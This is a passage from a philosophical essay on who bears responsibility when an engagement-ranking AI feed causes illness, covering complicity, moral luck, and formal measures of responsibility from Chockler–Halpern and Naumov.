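Every director has a consistent view, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons for changing the rule and a majority then votes against changing it. To be consistent, the board would have to let its answers to the first three questions settle the fourth. It would then change the rule even though every director opposes the change. So an organisation's judgement can differ from that of all its members, and the organisation can go wrong in a way that none of them did.

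This view places most of the blame on the company rather than on any of the four people, because the company had the analyst's finding somewhere in its files and could have stopped the system. The product manager, the engineer and the executive would answer only for their own parts. The user isn't to blame, because he doesn't belong to the company.

Thompson objects that organisations can't suffer or reform by themselves. If the company pays a fine, shareholders lose money and employees may lose their jobs, including those who joined after the harm was done. Blaming only the organisation also means treating all its members as blameworthy or excusing them all. The executive could then treat the fine as a business cost and carry on as before.

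List and Pettit can accept much of this, because they think members can be responsible as well. Thompson objects to blaming *only* the organisation, but not to fining it, which he thinks society can do without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. The remaining disagreement is about whether any leftover blame belongs to the company itself. Someone who thinks companies can't really deserve blame would have to say that part of a preventable disaster was nobody's fault.

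### Blaming people for joining in

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are individually accountable for the harm they do together, even if their own acts made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that a single crew could say the city would have burned without them. Kutz thinks each crew is still accountable for the destruction, because its members intended to play their part in the raid.

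This idea fits a company much better than it fit the drivers and shoppers discussed earlier, who usually have no joint project. The product manager, the engineer and the executive all mean to contribute to a feed that holds people's attention, and each knows that the others do too. None of them can escape responsibility by showing that the illnesses would have occurred anyway. The user only wants something to read, so he is not complicit even though his clicks helped to train the model.

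However, the bomber crews knew they were burning a city, whereas the staff of the ranking company were trying to increase attention, and the illnesses were a side effect. If taking part in the project is enough for blame, then the person who cleans the company's offices may be complicit in an illness that nobody there had heard of. Kutz could exclude the cleaner by requiring people to know, or to be in a position to know, about the harm. But the company had divided that knowledge among its staff, so the product manager would be complicit, the executive might be, and the engineer probably wouldn't be. Thompson's criteria gave roughly the same result.

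Kutz's view is still useful once the facts are widely known. If everyone learned of the analyst's finding and the staff kept working as before, each could say that resigning would change nothing, and Kutz explains why that would be a poor excuse.

### Duties to change the system

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought looking for culprits was often the wrong response to this kind of harm. Her main example was the clothing industry, in which factory managers, importers and shoppers mostly follow accepted rules and together keep sweatshops going. She distinguished liability for past harm from a forward-looking responsibility, which belongs to everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure. People meet this responsibility by working with others to change the structure, and having it does not mean they are guilty.

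How much each person should do depends partly on how much power they have, how much they benefit, how strong their interest in change is and how easily they can organise with others. The executive has the most power and so should do the most. The engineer and the product manager can't change the company's policy alone, but they could ask together for a health study. Young believed that victims share this responsibility, since they have the greatest interest in change. The user would therefore have some duty to press for a safer feed, though he could hardly act on it before someone told him about the risk.

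In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "responsibility": being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify one's conduct. She observes that debates about AI have concentrated on authorship and, to some extent, justification. Young's proposal mostly concerns the duty of care, which those debates have neglected.

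Martha Nussbaum raised the main difficulty in her foreword to Young's last book. Suppose the executive has a duty this year to find out whether the feed is harmful, and she does nothing. If she still deserves no blame next year, when that failure is in the past, it is hard to see what it meant to say she had a duty. Young accepted that we can criticise people who do too little, but criticising someone for failing in a duty is very close to blaming them.

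Thompson makes a related complaint about the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commissioners said they would identify lessons without blaming individuals, and one of the chairs later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson replies that an account that omits individual responsibility is a poor guide for people who will have to make such decisions in future.

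His own proposal combines the two approaches. An inquiry first works out which failures came from individuals and which from the organisation's structure. The organisation then appoints particular people to monitor the structure and recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He admits that this solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people.

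At the ranking company, the overseer might be a health officer who compares illness rates between users of the current system and users of last year's version. Thompson says overseers need to be both independent and knowledgeable, and that these requirements can conflict. An officer whose bonus depended on users' attention would not be independent, while an outsider would be but might never hear about the worrying spreadsheet that everyone on the team knows about.

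### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, went further than Young in a 2016 paper on what he calls faultless responsibility. He considers harm that arises from a network of people and machines whose separate actions are morally neutral. By default, he would hold every agent in the network that causally contributed to the harm fully responsible, whatever they intended, though that default can be overridden.

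Floridi takes part of his idea from backpropagation, a method for training neural networks. The training program measures the error in the network's output and works backwards through the connections, adjusting each one to reduce the error. Floridi wants to pass responsibility back through a group in a similar way, so that everyone involved has a reason to change what they do. He also draws on strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

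All four people in the ranking example are then responsible by default, and so are the other 999,999 users whose clicks trained the model. Each is fully responsible, so the executive can't claim a smaller share of responsibility because many others contributed. Oddly, though, if the user falls ill, he is also fully responsible for a harm that he himself suffers.

The case against Floridi depends on what "responsible" means. If it means blameworthy, he is blaming people who had no knowledge and almost no control, which most people would consider unjust. If it only means that everyone should help to fix the system, his view is close to Young's. In either case, his view may not change anyone's behaviour, because Thompson warns that people are unlikely to act if everyone is responsible.

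Perhaps the most useful part of the proposal is that it holds contributors responsible by default. Normally, someone who blames the engineer has to show what he did wrong. On Floridi's approach, the engineer would have to show why he should be excused, for instance by proving that he had asked for health data and his manager had refused. The user could easily clear himself. Knowledge and control would matter again, but the burden of proof would fall on people who are much more likely than the victims to have the evidence.

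### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, thinks these difficulties look worse than they are because people forget how machine learning works. A learning system needs an objective before it can learn, and a person has to choose it. People also choose the training data, the audience and the safeguards. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, describes an AI system's output as a composite of these human intentions. He proposes tracing each harm back through five layers, numbered 0 to 4.

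| Layer | What belongs there | In the ranking example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system is meant to increase or reduce | The product manager chooses minutes spent |
| 1. Training | Data, model design and later refinement | The engineer trains the model on users' clicks |
| 2. Deployment | Audience, settings, safeguards and warnings | The executive lets a million people use the feed without a warning |
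| 3. Use | Instructions, prompts and misuse | The user reads and clicks |
| 4. Continuing care | Watching for harm and correcting it | The product manager hears of a possible risk, and the executive never asks |

At each layer, Hilbert asks three questions that courts already use: whether the party's conduct was intentional under some description, whether it caused the harm and harm of that kind was foreseeable, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. More specific intentions bring more responsibility, so someone who deliberately trained a feed to make people ill would be more culpable than someone who carelessly ignored the possibility.

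He illustrates this with dice. The maker of a one-sided die knows exactly how it will land, while the maker of an ordinary die doesn't but still chooses the probabilities. If some harm occurred whenever the same number came up five times in a row, the maker could calculate the risk and would have to reduce it or warn people. (Hilbert puts this chance at 0.01 per cent, which is right for one particular number. For any number it is about 0.08 per cent.) A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer doesn't choose any particular answer but is responsible for the distribution of answers, including the rare harmful ones.

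This is a direct reply to Matthias, who thought that statistical knowledge could not settle responsibility. It fits the ranking system because a one in ten million risk per inference is a property of the distribution. Hilbert says the chain of human intention would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that did not come from any human choice, and he thinks no existing system can do that.

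The product manager bears the most blame of the four. At Layer 0 she was at most negligent, because she intended to increase attention and had no evidence of illness. Her fault at Layer 4 is more serious, because she had been told of a possible risk and kept it to herself. The executive was negligent at Layers 2 and 4 if someone in her position should have asked about health. The engineer is responsible at Layer 1 only if a competent engineer would have checked for side effects.

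In discussing social media, Hilbert divides responsibility between the companies that deploy engagement-maximising feeds and the adults who use them. Companies could reduce their share by offering less addictive designs and warning people about the risk of addiction. The invented user got no warning and had no way to detect an extra risk of about 1 in 2,740 a year, so it would be unfair to hold him partly responsible.

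The proposal has two weaknesses even when the harm is foreseeable. First, an unbroken chain of intentions doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for the result. The product manager intended to increase attention, and holding them responsible for illness requires a further argument. Second, that argument depends almost entirely on foreseeability, so the layers are mainly useful for finding someone who should have foreseen the harm.

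The layers also separate stages of work better than they separate people. Hilbert's example of the difficulty of dividing responsibility involves a user and four companies, each doing a different job. In the ranking example, one company occupies four of the five layers, and twenty teams may work on Layer 1 alone, so the problem of many hands recurs within that layer.

Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI. That doesn't make his argument right or wrong, but the argument does support one side in current lawsuits.

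### Harm that nobody could foresee

Hilbert's approach deals unevenly with harm that no layer could foresee. He doesn't require anyone to have predicted a particular output, only that the *category* of harm was a foreseeable risk of the system, so a great deal depends on how broadly the category is described. Any company that follows the news could foresee "harm to the health of people who use a feed designed to hold their attention", but it may not be able to foresee one particular illness caused by alarming posts through some unknown mechanism. Hilbert gives no rule for choosing between broad and narrow descriptions, and in a disputed case the choice could decide who is responsible.

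If nobody could have foreseen the harm, even in broad terms, Layer 4 still requires people to watch for harm after release and respond to it, so the product manager's duty begins when the analyst writes to her. Under the scheme, she is not to blame for the illnesses before then unless somebody should have looked sooner. Looking sooner might not have helped, because the year-long trial described earlier would miss the harm slightly more than half the time. A company could run that trial honestly, find nothing and make another 365 people ill the following year without anyone being at fault at any layer.

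For cases like this, Hilbert offers a way to compensate people but no way to assign blame. He mentions strict liability and suggests funds modelled on those for vaccines and nuclear accidents. These funds would supplement liability for fault, not replace it. In the United States, a tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a fund that compensates people for injuries. About 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

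A similar fund could work for the ranking system, but not under the rules of an American scheme for radiation exposure that Hilbert also cites. That scheme compensates people if there is at least an even chance that radiation made them ill. No patient in the invented example would qualify, because the chance that the feed caused any one of the 10,365 cases is about 3.5 per cent. The fund would have to pay every patient a small amount instead. If each illness cost £50,000, a levy of half a penny per inference would raise £18.25 million a year, enough to cover 365 illnesses, or about £1,760 for each patient if divided equally. Most of the money would go to people whom the system never harmed, and those it did harm would receive far less than they had lost.

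## Moral luck and blame for results outside anyone's control

People often blame one company more than another even when luck is the only difference between them, which seems unfair. This is the problem of moral luck, which the philosopher Bernard Williams raised in 1976 and Thomas Nagel developed in a reply.

### Nagel's conflict

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they control. Physical force, involuntary movement and ignorance excuse people because they take away control. It seems to follow that two people deserve the same blame if they differ only in ways that neither could control.

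People judge each other partly by results they don't control. Suppose two lorry drivers both neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one lorry, and the driver can't stop in time. Nagel thinks that driver will blame himself for the child's death, while the other would have to blame himself only slightly for neglecting his brakes. Yet they were equally negligent, and neither controlled where the child ran. Similarly, attempted murder carries a lighter legal penalty than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

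Nagel doesn't think such judgements are just passing emotions, because people can make them before they know the result. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the tap running knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't.

He distinguishes four kinds of luck.

- Outcome luck is luck in how an act turns out, as with the two lorry drivers.
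- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Someone who left Germany on business in 1930 and led a harmless life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed.
- Constitutive luck is luck in a person's character. People condemn an envious man even if he hides his envy, although he didn't choose his temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that lead a person to act. If events before a liar's birth made the lie inevitable, the liar controlled none of them. This is the old problem of free will.

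If luck of every kind were an excuse, hardly anyone could be blamed for anything. Nagel says the area left for moral judgement would shrink to "an extensionless point". But he did not think people could give up the idea that blame requires control, since it seems right each time they apply it to a new case. He believed the problem had, in a sense, no solution.

### Williams's lorry driver

Williams's example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about the accident may regret it, but the driver will feel something a bystander can't, which Williams called agent-regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the central thought in agent-regret is that things would have been much better if one had acted differently. People also express it differently from a bystander's regret, for example by offering to compensate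 the victim. Williams thought there was "something special about his relation to this happening" that remains even when everyone agrees the driver wasn't at fault.

Nagel says this driver will feel terrible but won't have to reproach himself, so the case is one of moral luck only if the driver was at least slightly negligent. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes Williams as expecting something like self-reproach even from a driver who was sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed.

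If agent-regret includes the belief that one did wrong, the careful driver's feeling is a mistake. The feeling makes more sense as a response to having killed a child, which he did whether or not he was careful. Most people would be disturbed by a driver who said that the death had no more to do with him than with anyone else.

### Whether luck changes blame

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that luck makes anyone more or less blameworthy. He distinguishes how much a person is to blame (the degree of blame) from how many things the person is to blame for (its scope). On his view, the driver who killed the child is to blame for the neglected brakes and the death, and the other driver is to blame only for the brakes, but they are equally blameworthy. This explains why the two drivers seem to be in different positions without implying that either is a worse person because of where a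 child happened to run.

Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to circumstances and to most of a person's character. In his example, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and didn't hear the insults. Zimmerman considers Georg just as blameworthy as George, even though Georg hasn't done anything to be blamed for. Many people will find this hard to accept. Nathan Hanna imagines Jenny, who lives in a peaceful society and so has never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyrant. She would have collaborated with a regime like the Nazis, but Hanna doesn't think she is as culpable as someone who did collaborate.

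One can reject outcome luck without going so far. David Enoch compares moral judgement with judging a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. Whether the coach chose sensibly depends on what she knew at the time, not on whether the ball went in. Enoch adds that the quality of a decision predicts what someone will do next better than its result does. Nagel thought political decisions were different. If the American Revolution had ended in bloodshed and greater repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots, even though their attempt was noble.

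The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that results do affect blameworthiness. His case, which *Wrongdoing by Results* traces to a 1994 essay, relies on how people feel. They resent someone who harmed them more than someone who might have but didn't, and they feel guiltier when their own carelessness hurts somebody. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also thinks Nagel's standard of control is too strict. A gunman who kills his target controlled the killing in the ordinary sense, even though he could not have stopped a freak wind from blowing the bullet off course.

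Michael Otsuka limits this view by saying that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame. Someone who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk may then be more to blame if it turns out badly. On this account, Williams's careful driver deserves no blame, but a reckless driver who kills somebody deserves more blame than one who gets home safely.

Robert Hartman defends outcome luck by comparing three would-be assassins. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, one fires but hits a passing bird, and one kills her target. Hartman thinks the assassin who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird, although only luck separates them. He concludes by analogy that the assassin who hit the bird is less blameworthy than the killer. Critics can reply that the first two seem equally blameworthy, in which case the analogy would not support his conclusion.

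Other philosophers think that luck affects only what people can know about each other. Observers rarely know exactly how careless a driver was, so they take an accident as evidence of carelessness. If they knew everything, they should blame equally careless drivers equally. In a passage quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines two equally negligent drivers, Bert, who kills someone, and Carol, who doesn't. Once she knows how luck affected them both, Thomson feels no more indignation at Bert than at Carol. Some experiments also suggest that people judge the same conduct as more careless when it turns out badly.

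Luck might also affect what people should do afterwards. Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires. On this view, Bert should do more than Carol for the dead person's family, although he is no more blameworthy. Moore objects that if it is appropriate for Bert to blame himself more, there is no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. Wolf's defenders could answer that Bert can help the family without thinking he was worse than Carol, just as someone can be generous without owing anything.

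Henning Jensen gives a practical reason for treating the drivers differently. Everyone takes some risks, and if people were fully blamed for every careless moment, they would have to be so careful that they could hardly function. Requiring those who do cause harm to compensate for it also lets them restore their integrity.

### Two teams that ran the same tests

Suppose two teams release the hypothetical ranking system, one to a million people on the coast and the other to a million people inland. Both rely on the same trial in a third region, which found no effect on health. People on the coast turn out to have an inherited sensitivity to the feed's effects. The coastal team's feed makes about 365 people ill each year, and the inland team's feed makes nobody ill.

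If both teams did everything anyone could reasonably ask, neither is blameworthy. Members of the coastal team may feel agent-regret, as Williams's driver does, and perhaps they should offer to help the people who are ill.

Now suppose a doctor advised both teams to check whether their users differed from the people in the trial, and both skipped the check, which would have taken a month. It would have revealed the danger on the coast and found nothing inland. The teams were equally careless, but philosophers disagree about whether one is more blameworthy.

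| View | Is the coastal team more blameworthy? | What differs between the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | No | The coastal team is to blame for more things |
| Moore | Yes | The coastal team's carelessness caused illness |
| Luck affects only knowledge | No | Outsiders have more evidence against the coastal team until they learn that both skipped the check |
| Wolf | No | The coastal team should do more for the people who are ill |

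Under all four views, the coastal team can owe its victims something. The views matter more for the inland team, which could easily escape notice. A regulator who looked only at results would investigate the coastal team and leave the inland team free to skip the same check in its next region. Enoch's point about prediction is a good reason to treat the two alike, at least when deciding who needs supervision.

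Levy (2019) points out in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* that judging by results can also favour the rich. If two people drive equally dangerously, the richer one may have a more responsive car and be able to pay for the medical care of anyone he hits. A wealthy company could similarly skip the check, pay for early treatment and end up with less harm to answer for than an equally careless poor company.

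Moore's view still has some support, because someone made ill by the coastal feed has a complaint against the coastal team that nobody has against the inland team. Zimmerman can account for this by saying that the coastal team is to blame for the illness. That explanation is enough only if the victim's greater resentment is a judgement about what the team did rather than about how bad the team was.

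### What accumulation changes

The usual examples of moral luck involve one bullet or one child in the road, where a small change could have prevented any harm. Repetition removes much of this luck. Suppose that two companies run the ranking system on a million people each, that the two populations are equally sensitive, and that cases of illness are independent.

| Time running | Expected illnesses at each company | Chance that only one company has harmed anyone | Typical gap between the companies, as a share of the expected number |
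|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 47 per cent | 141 per cent |
| One week | 7 | 0.2 per cent | 53 per cent |
| One year | 365 | Practically zero | 7 per cent |

After one day, the companies could easily be in the same position as the two lorry drivers. After a year, both will have made hundreds of people ill, and their totals will typically differ by about 27. Moore and Zimmerman would then have little to disagree about, because even if blame rose in proportion to harm, one company would usually deserve only slightly more blame than the other.

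Levy says that a result is not lucky if it was bound to happen in nearly any similar situation. In his example, Newt drives recklessly down a crowded high street on the morning of a parade and injures Hedgehog. Newt didn't control whether she hit Hedgehog or anyone else, but she wasn't unlucky to hit someone, because that is what usually happens when people drive like that near a crowd. Hartman disagrees with this definition of luck and thinks that lack of control is enough to create the puzzle of moral luck.

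This disagreement makes little difference to a company that knows the risk per inference. Chance changes the yearly total only within the narrow range calculated earlier, so the company's executives can't plead bad luck in the outcome. They might still plead bad luck in being the kind of people who ignore such risks, and Levy would be sympathetic, because he thinks luck in character and circumstances undermines responsibility for everything people do.

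Repetition does not remove the luck of which population a team serves. After ten years the coastal team should expect 3,650 victims and the inland team still none. Levy allows that a result can be a matter of luck if it is uncommon within some comparison group, even if it was never likely to be different. The coastal team was unlucky if one region in a hundred is sensitive, but if ninety-nine are, its result was normal and the inland team was lucky.

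This could be either outcome luck or circumstantial luck. The sensitivity existed before the release, so it looks like part of the coastal team's circumstances. But both teams faced the same choice with the same information, so it also looks like luck in how the choice turned out. Anyone who accepts circumstantial luck but rejects outcome luck has to decide how to distinguish the two.

What other companies deploy also remains a matter of luck. In the earlier example, where people fall ill only above 25 inferences a day, two feeds supplying ten each harm nobody. If a third company enters the market and supplies another ten, the first company contributes to illness without having changed anything.

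The philosophers Carolina Sartorio and Sara Bernstein think the number of contributors can affect how responsible each one is. Bernstein compares two shootings, each by two assassins. Either shot would have killed the first victim, but the second is so hardy that both shots are needed. Three feeds are like the assassins of the hardy victim, because all three are needed to cause the harm. With four feeds, any three would be enough.

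Whether each company contributes more with three feeds or with four depends on what causation is. If a cause has to be pivotal, each company contributes more when there are three. If causes work by transferring something like energy to the result, each may contribute more when there are four. Matthew Talbert objects that changing one's theory of causation shouldn't change how much blame anyone deserves. He concludes that the size of a causal contribution doesn't affect the degree of blame, so the outcome doesn't either. If he is right, a company can't use the arrival of a fourth feed as an excuse. A company can also see which other feeds its users have, so once it knows about the limit of 25, it can't treat its competitors as bad luck.

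The last kind of luck is luck in what a company could know. Suppose two companies serve equally sensitive populations and each runs the year-long trial described earlier, which has about a 44 per cent chance of detecting the harm. The chance that exactly one of them gets a warning is then 49 per cent. If that company ignores the warning, its managers are clearly blameworthy. The other company's managers may be no better, but they never had to decide how to respond to a warning.

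Zimmerman would blame both sets of managers equally if the second would also have ignored a warning. That is hard to establish, though their response to warnings about other products would be some evidence. Philip Swenson offers a different reason to think such luck is fair: a chance to deserve blame usually comes with a chance to deserve praise. Suppose Alice finds a drowning child on a walk and Claire finds nobody. Alice has a 90 per cent chance of saving the child and earning 10 units of praise, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to act and earning 90 units of blame. Her expected score is zero, the same as Claire's. By this reasoning, the warned managers were not treated unfairly, because they could have earned credit by withdrawing the feed. But the balance depends on the numbers Swenson assigns, and many people would give managers very little credit for withdrawing a product that they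 knew was making people ill.

A company's ignorance of the harm is also partly a choice. If four such companies pooled their trial results, their chance of detecting the harm would rise to about 95 per cent, so a company that refused to share its data couldn't attribute all of its ignorance to luck.

### Regret without a known victim

Suppose an engineer on the coastal team took every reasonable precaution and later learns that the feed made 365 people ill. He resembles Williams's lorry driver, except that he will never know which of the 10,365 patients he helped to harm. It may seem odd for him to feel agent-regret about harm he knows only as a statistic.

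A smaller case suggests that he doesn't need to know who was harmed. A pharmacist gives medicine to 28 seriously ill patients, all of whom die. Investigators find that one bottle was contaminated at the factory and killed the patient who took it, while the other 27 died of their disease. The records are lost, so nobody can tell who had that bottle. The pharmacist did nothing wrong, but she would naturally feel worse than a pharmacist in another town. She knows that she gave somebody the contaminated bottle, and not knowing who it was might even make the feeling harder to bear. The chance that the feed caused any given coastal patient's case is about the same, roughly one in 28.

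The engineer's connection to the harm is weaker than hers, because many other people helped build and run the feed, and one of them might have trained the same model without him. He may therefore be wrong to think that things would have been much better if *he* had acted differently, although they would have been if the whole team had.

*Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* reports Enoch's suggestion that people feel something akin to agent-regret when their country or someone they love does something terrible. Nagel noticed that Americans who had opposed the Vietnam War from the start often felt compromised by it, though there was probably nothing they could have done to stop it. He admitted that the feeling might seem unintelligible, but thought that citizens were connected to their own country's crimes, if only through their taxes, in a way they weren't to another country's.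 An engineer who trained the model has a closer connection to the illnesses than a taxpayer has to a war. A user whose clicks were a millionth of the training data has a much weaker one, and it would be strange if he felt as the lorry driver does.

This regret is also harder to justify when a person has only added to a risk. A motorist whose drive carries a one in ten million chance of killing somebody has probably killed nobody, so she may have no death to regret. The engineer's case is different because, by stipulation, the feed did make people ill. In practice, he would usually have only a disputed estimate of the harm, and his regret would have to be as tentative as the evidence.

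Making amends is harder than feeling regret. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks for ways to respond without blame to people who cause harm by accident, and considers tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and restorative justice as possible guides. Restorative justice often brings together the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it. The engineer could meet some of the patients, but he would have to tell each of them that he had probably not caused their illness. He could more usefully support a fund for all the patients' treatment or help make the feed safer.

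The lorry driver can regret an accident that is over, but the coastal feed will make about 365 more people ill next year if it keeps running. Once the team knows this and can stop the feed, leaving it running makes its members like a driver who sets off knowing his brakes are faulty, rather than like Williams's careful driver.

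## Formal measures of shared responsibility

An engineer who regrets his part in 365 illnesses may want to know how large that part was. Philosophical arguments seldom give a figure, but computer scientists have proposed definitions that do. Some are based on how close an act came to being pivotal, some on whether anybody could have prevented the outcome, and some on the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened otherwise.

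### Degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote was pivotal, but it would be odd to say that none helped to cause the victory. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) count an act as a cause if it would have been pivotal in suitably altered circumstances. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it pivotal. An act that was already pivotal has degree 1, and an act that was not a cause has degree 0.

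In a 6–5 vote, each of the six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the candidate would have lost if that supporter had switched sides. In an 11–0 vote, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

The same formula applies to repeated exposures. Suppose a user of the ranking system goes through 3,650 inferences in a year, and any 3,000 of them are enough to cause illness. One exposure would be pivotal only if the total were exactly 3,000, which would require removing 650 others. Each exposure therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/651.

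| Case | Contributors | k | Degree of each | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 6–5 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 11 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Illness after any 3,000 of 3,650 exposures | 3,650 | 650 | 1/651 | 5.61 |
| Illness only after all 3,650 | 3,650 | 0 | 1 | 3,650 |
| Illness after any one | 3,650 | 3,649 | 1/3,650 | 1 |

The degrees of responsibility usually don't add up to one, so they are not shares of the harm. Equal division would give each exposure 1/3,650 in all three illness cases, but it would not show whether removing an exposure could have prevented the illness.

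A low degree means that removing one contribution would have achieved little by itself. Engineers may want this kind of redundancy. If any one of three components can keep a machine running, each has degree 1/3, and the machine survives the failure of any two. In a harmful system, the same redundancy makes the harm harder to prevent. If the company doubled the exposures to 7,300 and the limit stayed at 3,000, the degree of each exposure would fall to 1/4,301. The company can't defend itself with that figure, because running the rule has degree 1 in a model with a single variable for whether the company runs it.

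Lawyers have a related test called NESS, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Every exposure counts as a cause under this test because it belongs to some set of exactly 3,000, but the test doesn't assign degrees of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares NESS with the definition of causation on which those degrees are based.

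Chockler and Halpern admit that their measure misses some distinctions. A voter on the winning side has degree 1 whether the result is 1–0 or 100–99, yet someone in the larger majority might reasonably say that 99 other people voted the same way. One alternative is the Shapley value from game theory, which measures how often each participant's arrival makes the difference, across every possible order of joining. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) develop a measure of this kind in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*.

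Suppose a feed keeps running unless the executive and at least one of two engineers object, and nobody objects. Each of the three has degree 1/2, because one other objection would have made theirs pivotal. The Shapley value gives the executive two-thirds and each engineer one-sixth, because stopping the feed requires her objection but only one of theirs. These shares do add up to one, but they only compare people within a single case, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degrees to be comparable between cases. For the 3,650 interchangeable exposures, the Shapley value gives the same result as equal division.

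### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, given what they believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

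If each inference independently has a one in ten million chance of causing an illness, someone who knows this has a degree of blame of one ten-millionth per inference, equal to the expected harm discussed earlier. Someone who is certain that the feed is harmless has a degree of blame of 0, however many people fall ill.

This would reward the executive for never asking. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 if calculated from his actual beliefs but high if calculated from the beliefs he should have had, since the danger was well documented. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court would have to decide which to use before applying it.

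One can also calculate blame from what people know after the event. In another of their examples, Joe sprays insecticide on his field, which raises the risk that his neighbour Glenn will catch a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. A cold costs Glenn $300, so the spraying costs him $30 on average. But once Glenn has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spray caused it. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. The same calculation gives the ranking company a degree of blame of about 3.5 per cent for each patient's illness, so it would owe each patient the same amount as the equal payment from the compensation fund described earlier.

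### Gaps and diffusion

Pavel Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and several co-authors use a stricter idea of responsibility. They hold that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise, which they take to mean that at some point the person could have *guaranteed* that the outcome would not happen, whatever anyone else did. If harm occurs and no single person could have guaranteed this, there is a responsibility gap. If two or more people each could have, there is diffusion of responsibility. A responsibility gap of this kind comes from how a group divides up a decision, so it can arise without the learning machines that worried Matthias.

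*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates diffusion with two factories beside a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. A gap can arise if either factory's waste alone is enough to kill the fish. In the table, the factories choose at the same time.

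| What kills the fish | Who pollutes | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Who could have guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste from both | Both | 1 each | Both (diffusion) |
| Waste from either | Both | 1/2 each | Neither (gap) |
| Waste from either | Only A | 1 for A, 0 for B | Neither (gap) |

The result in the last row is hard to accept. Factory A killed the fish by itself, and they would have lived if A had not polluted. But A could not have guaranteed their survival in advance, since B might have polluted, so A is not responsible under the definition.

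*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes a similar problem with voting. Three people vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all vote to kill it. None could have saved the cat alone, so there is a responsibility gap, although most people would blame all three. The paper mentions another definition that matches this reaction, under which people are responsible if they did not make their best effort to prevent the harm. Here, that means voting to spare the cat.

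In the earlier example, users fall ill only above 25 inferences a day. Three feeds supplying ten inferences each produce diffusion, and four such feeds produce a gap.

Having people choose in turn can sometimes make someone responsible for a failure when no one would be if they chose separately. In Jiang and Naumov's example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman from each team to wear the same colour. If they choose separately and arrive in red, white and blue, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann chooses first and the men see her choice, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If the men choose first, only Ann can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible.

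But some gaps remain whatever order people decide in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have guaranteed that the prisoner would be spared either, because the governor might have refused. The same gap appears if the governor decides first, with the roles reversed.

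### What it takes to avoid them

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that a decision procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some point one person could guarantee either result. The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps, and it requires somebody to be responsible for a no as well as for a yes.

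The easy half of the proof is that a person who could have guaranteed either result could have prevented whichever one occurred. The harder half shows that no other kind of procedure works.

In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three that decides by majority vote. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have decided the question the other way herself at the start, so she remains responsible for whatever the committee does. An executive who could have settled the feed's objective herself would likewise remain responsible after leaving it to twenty teams.

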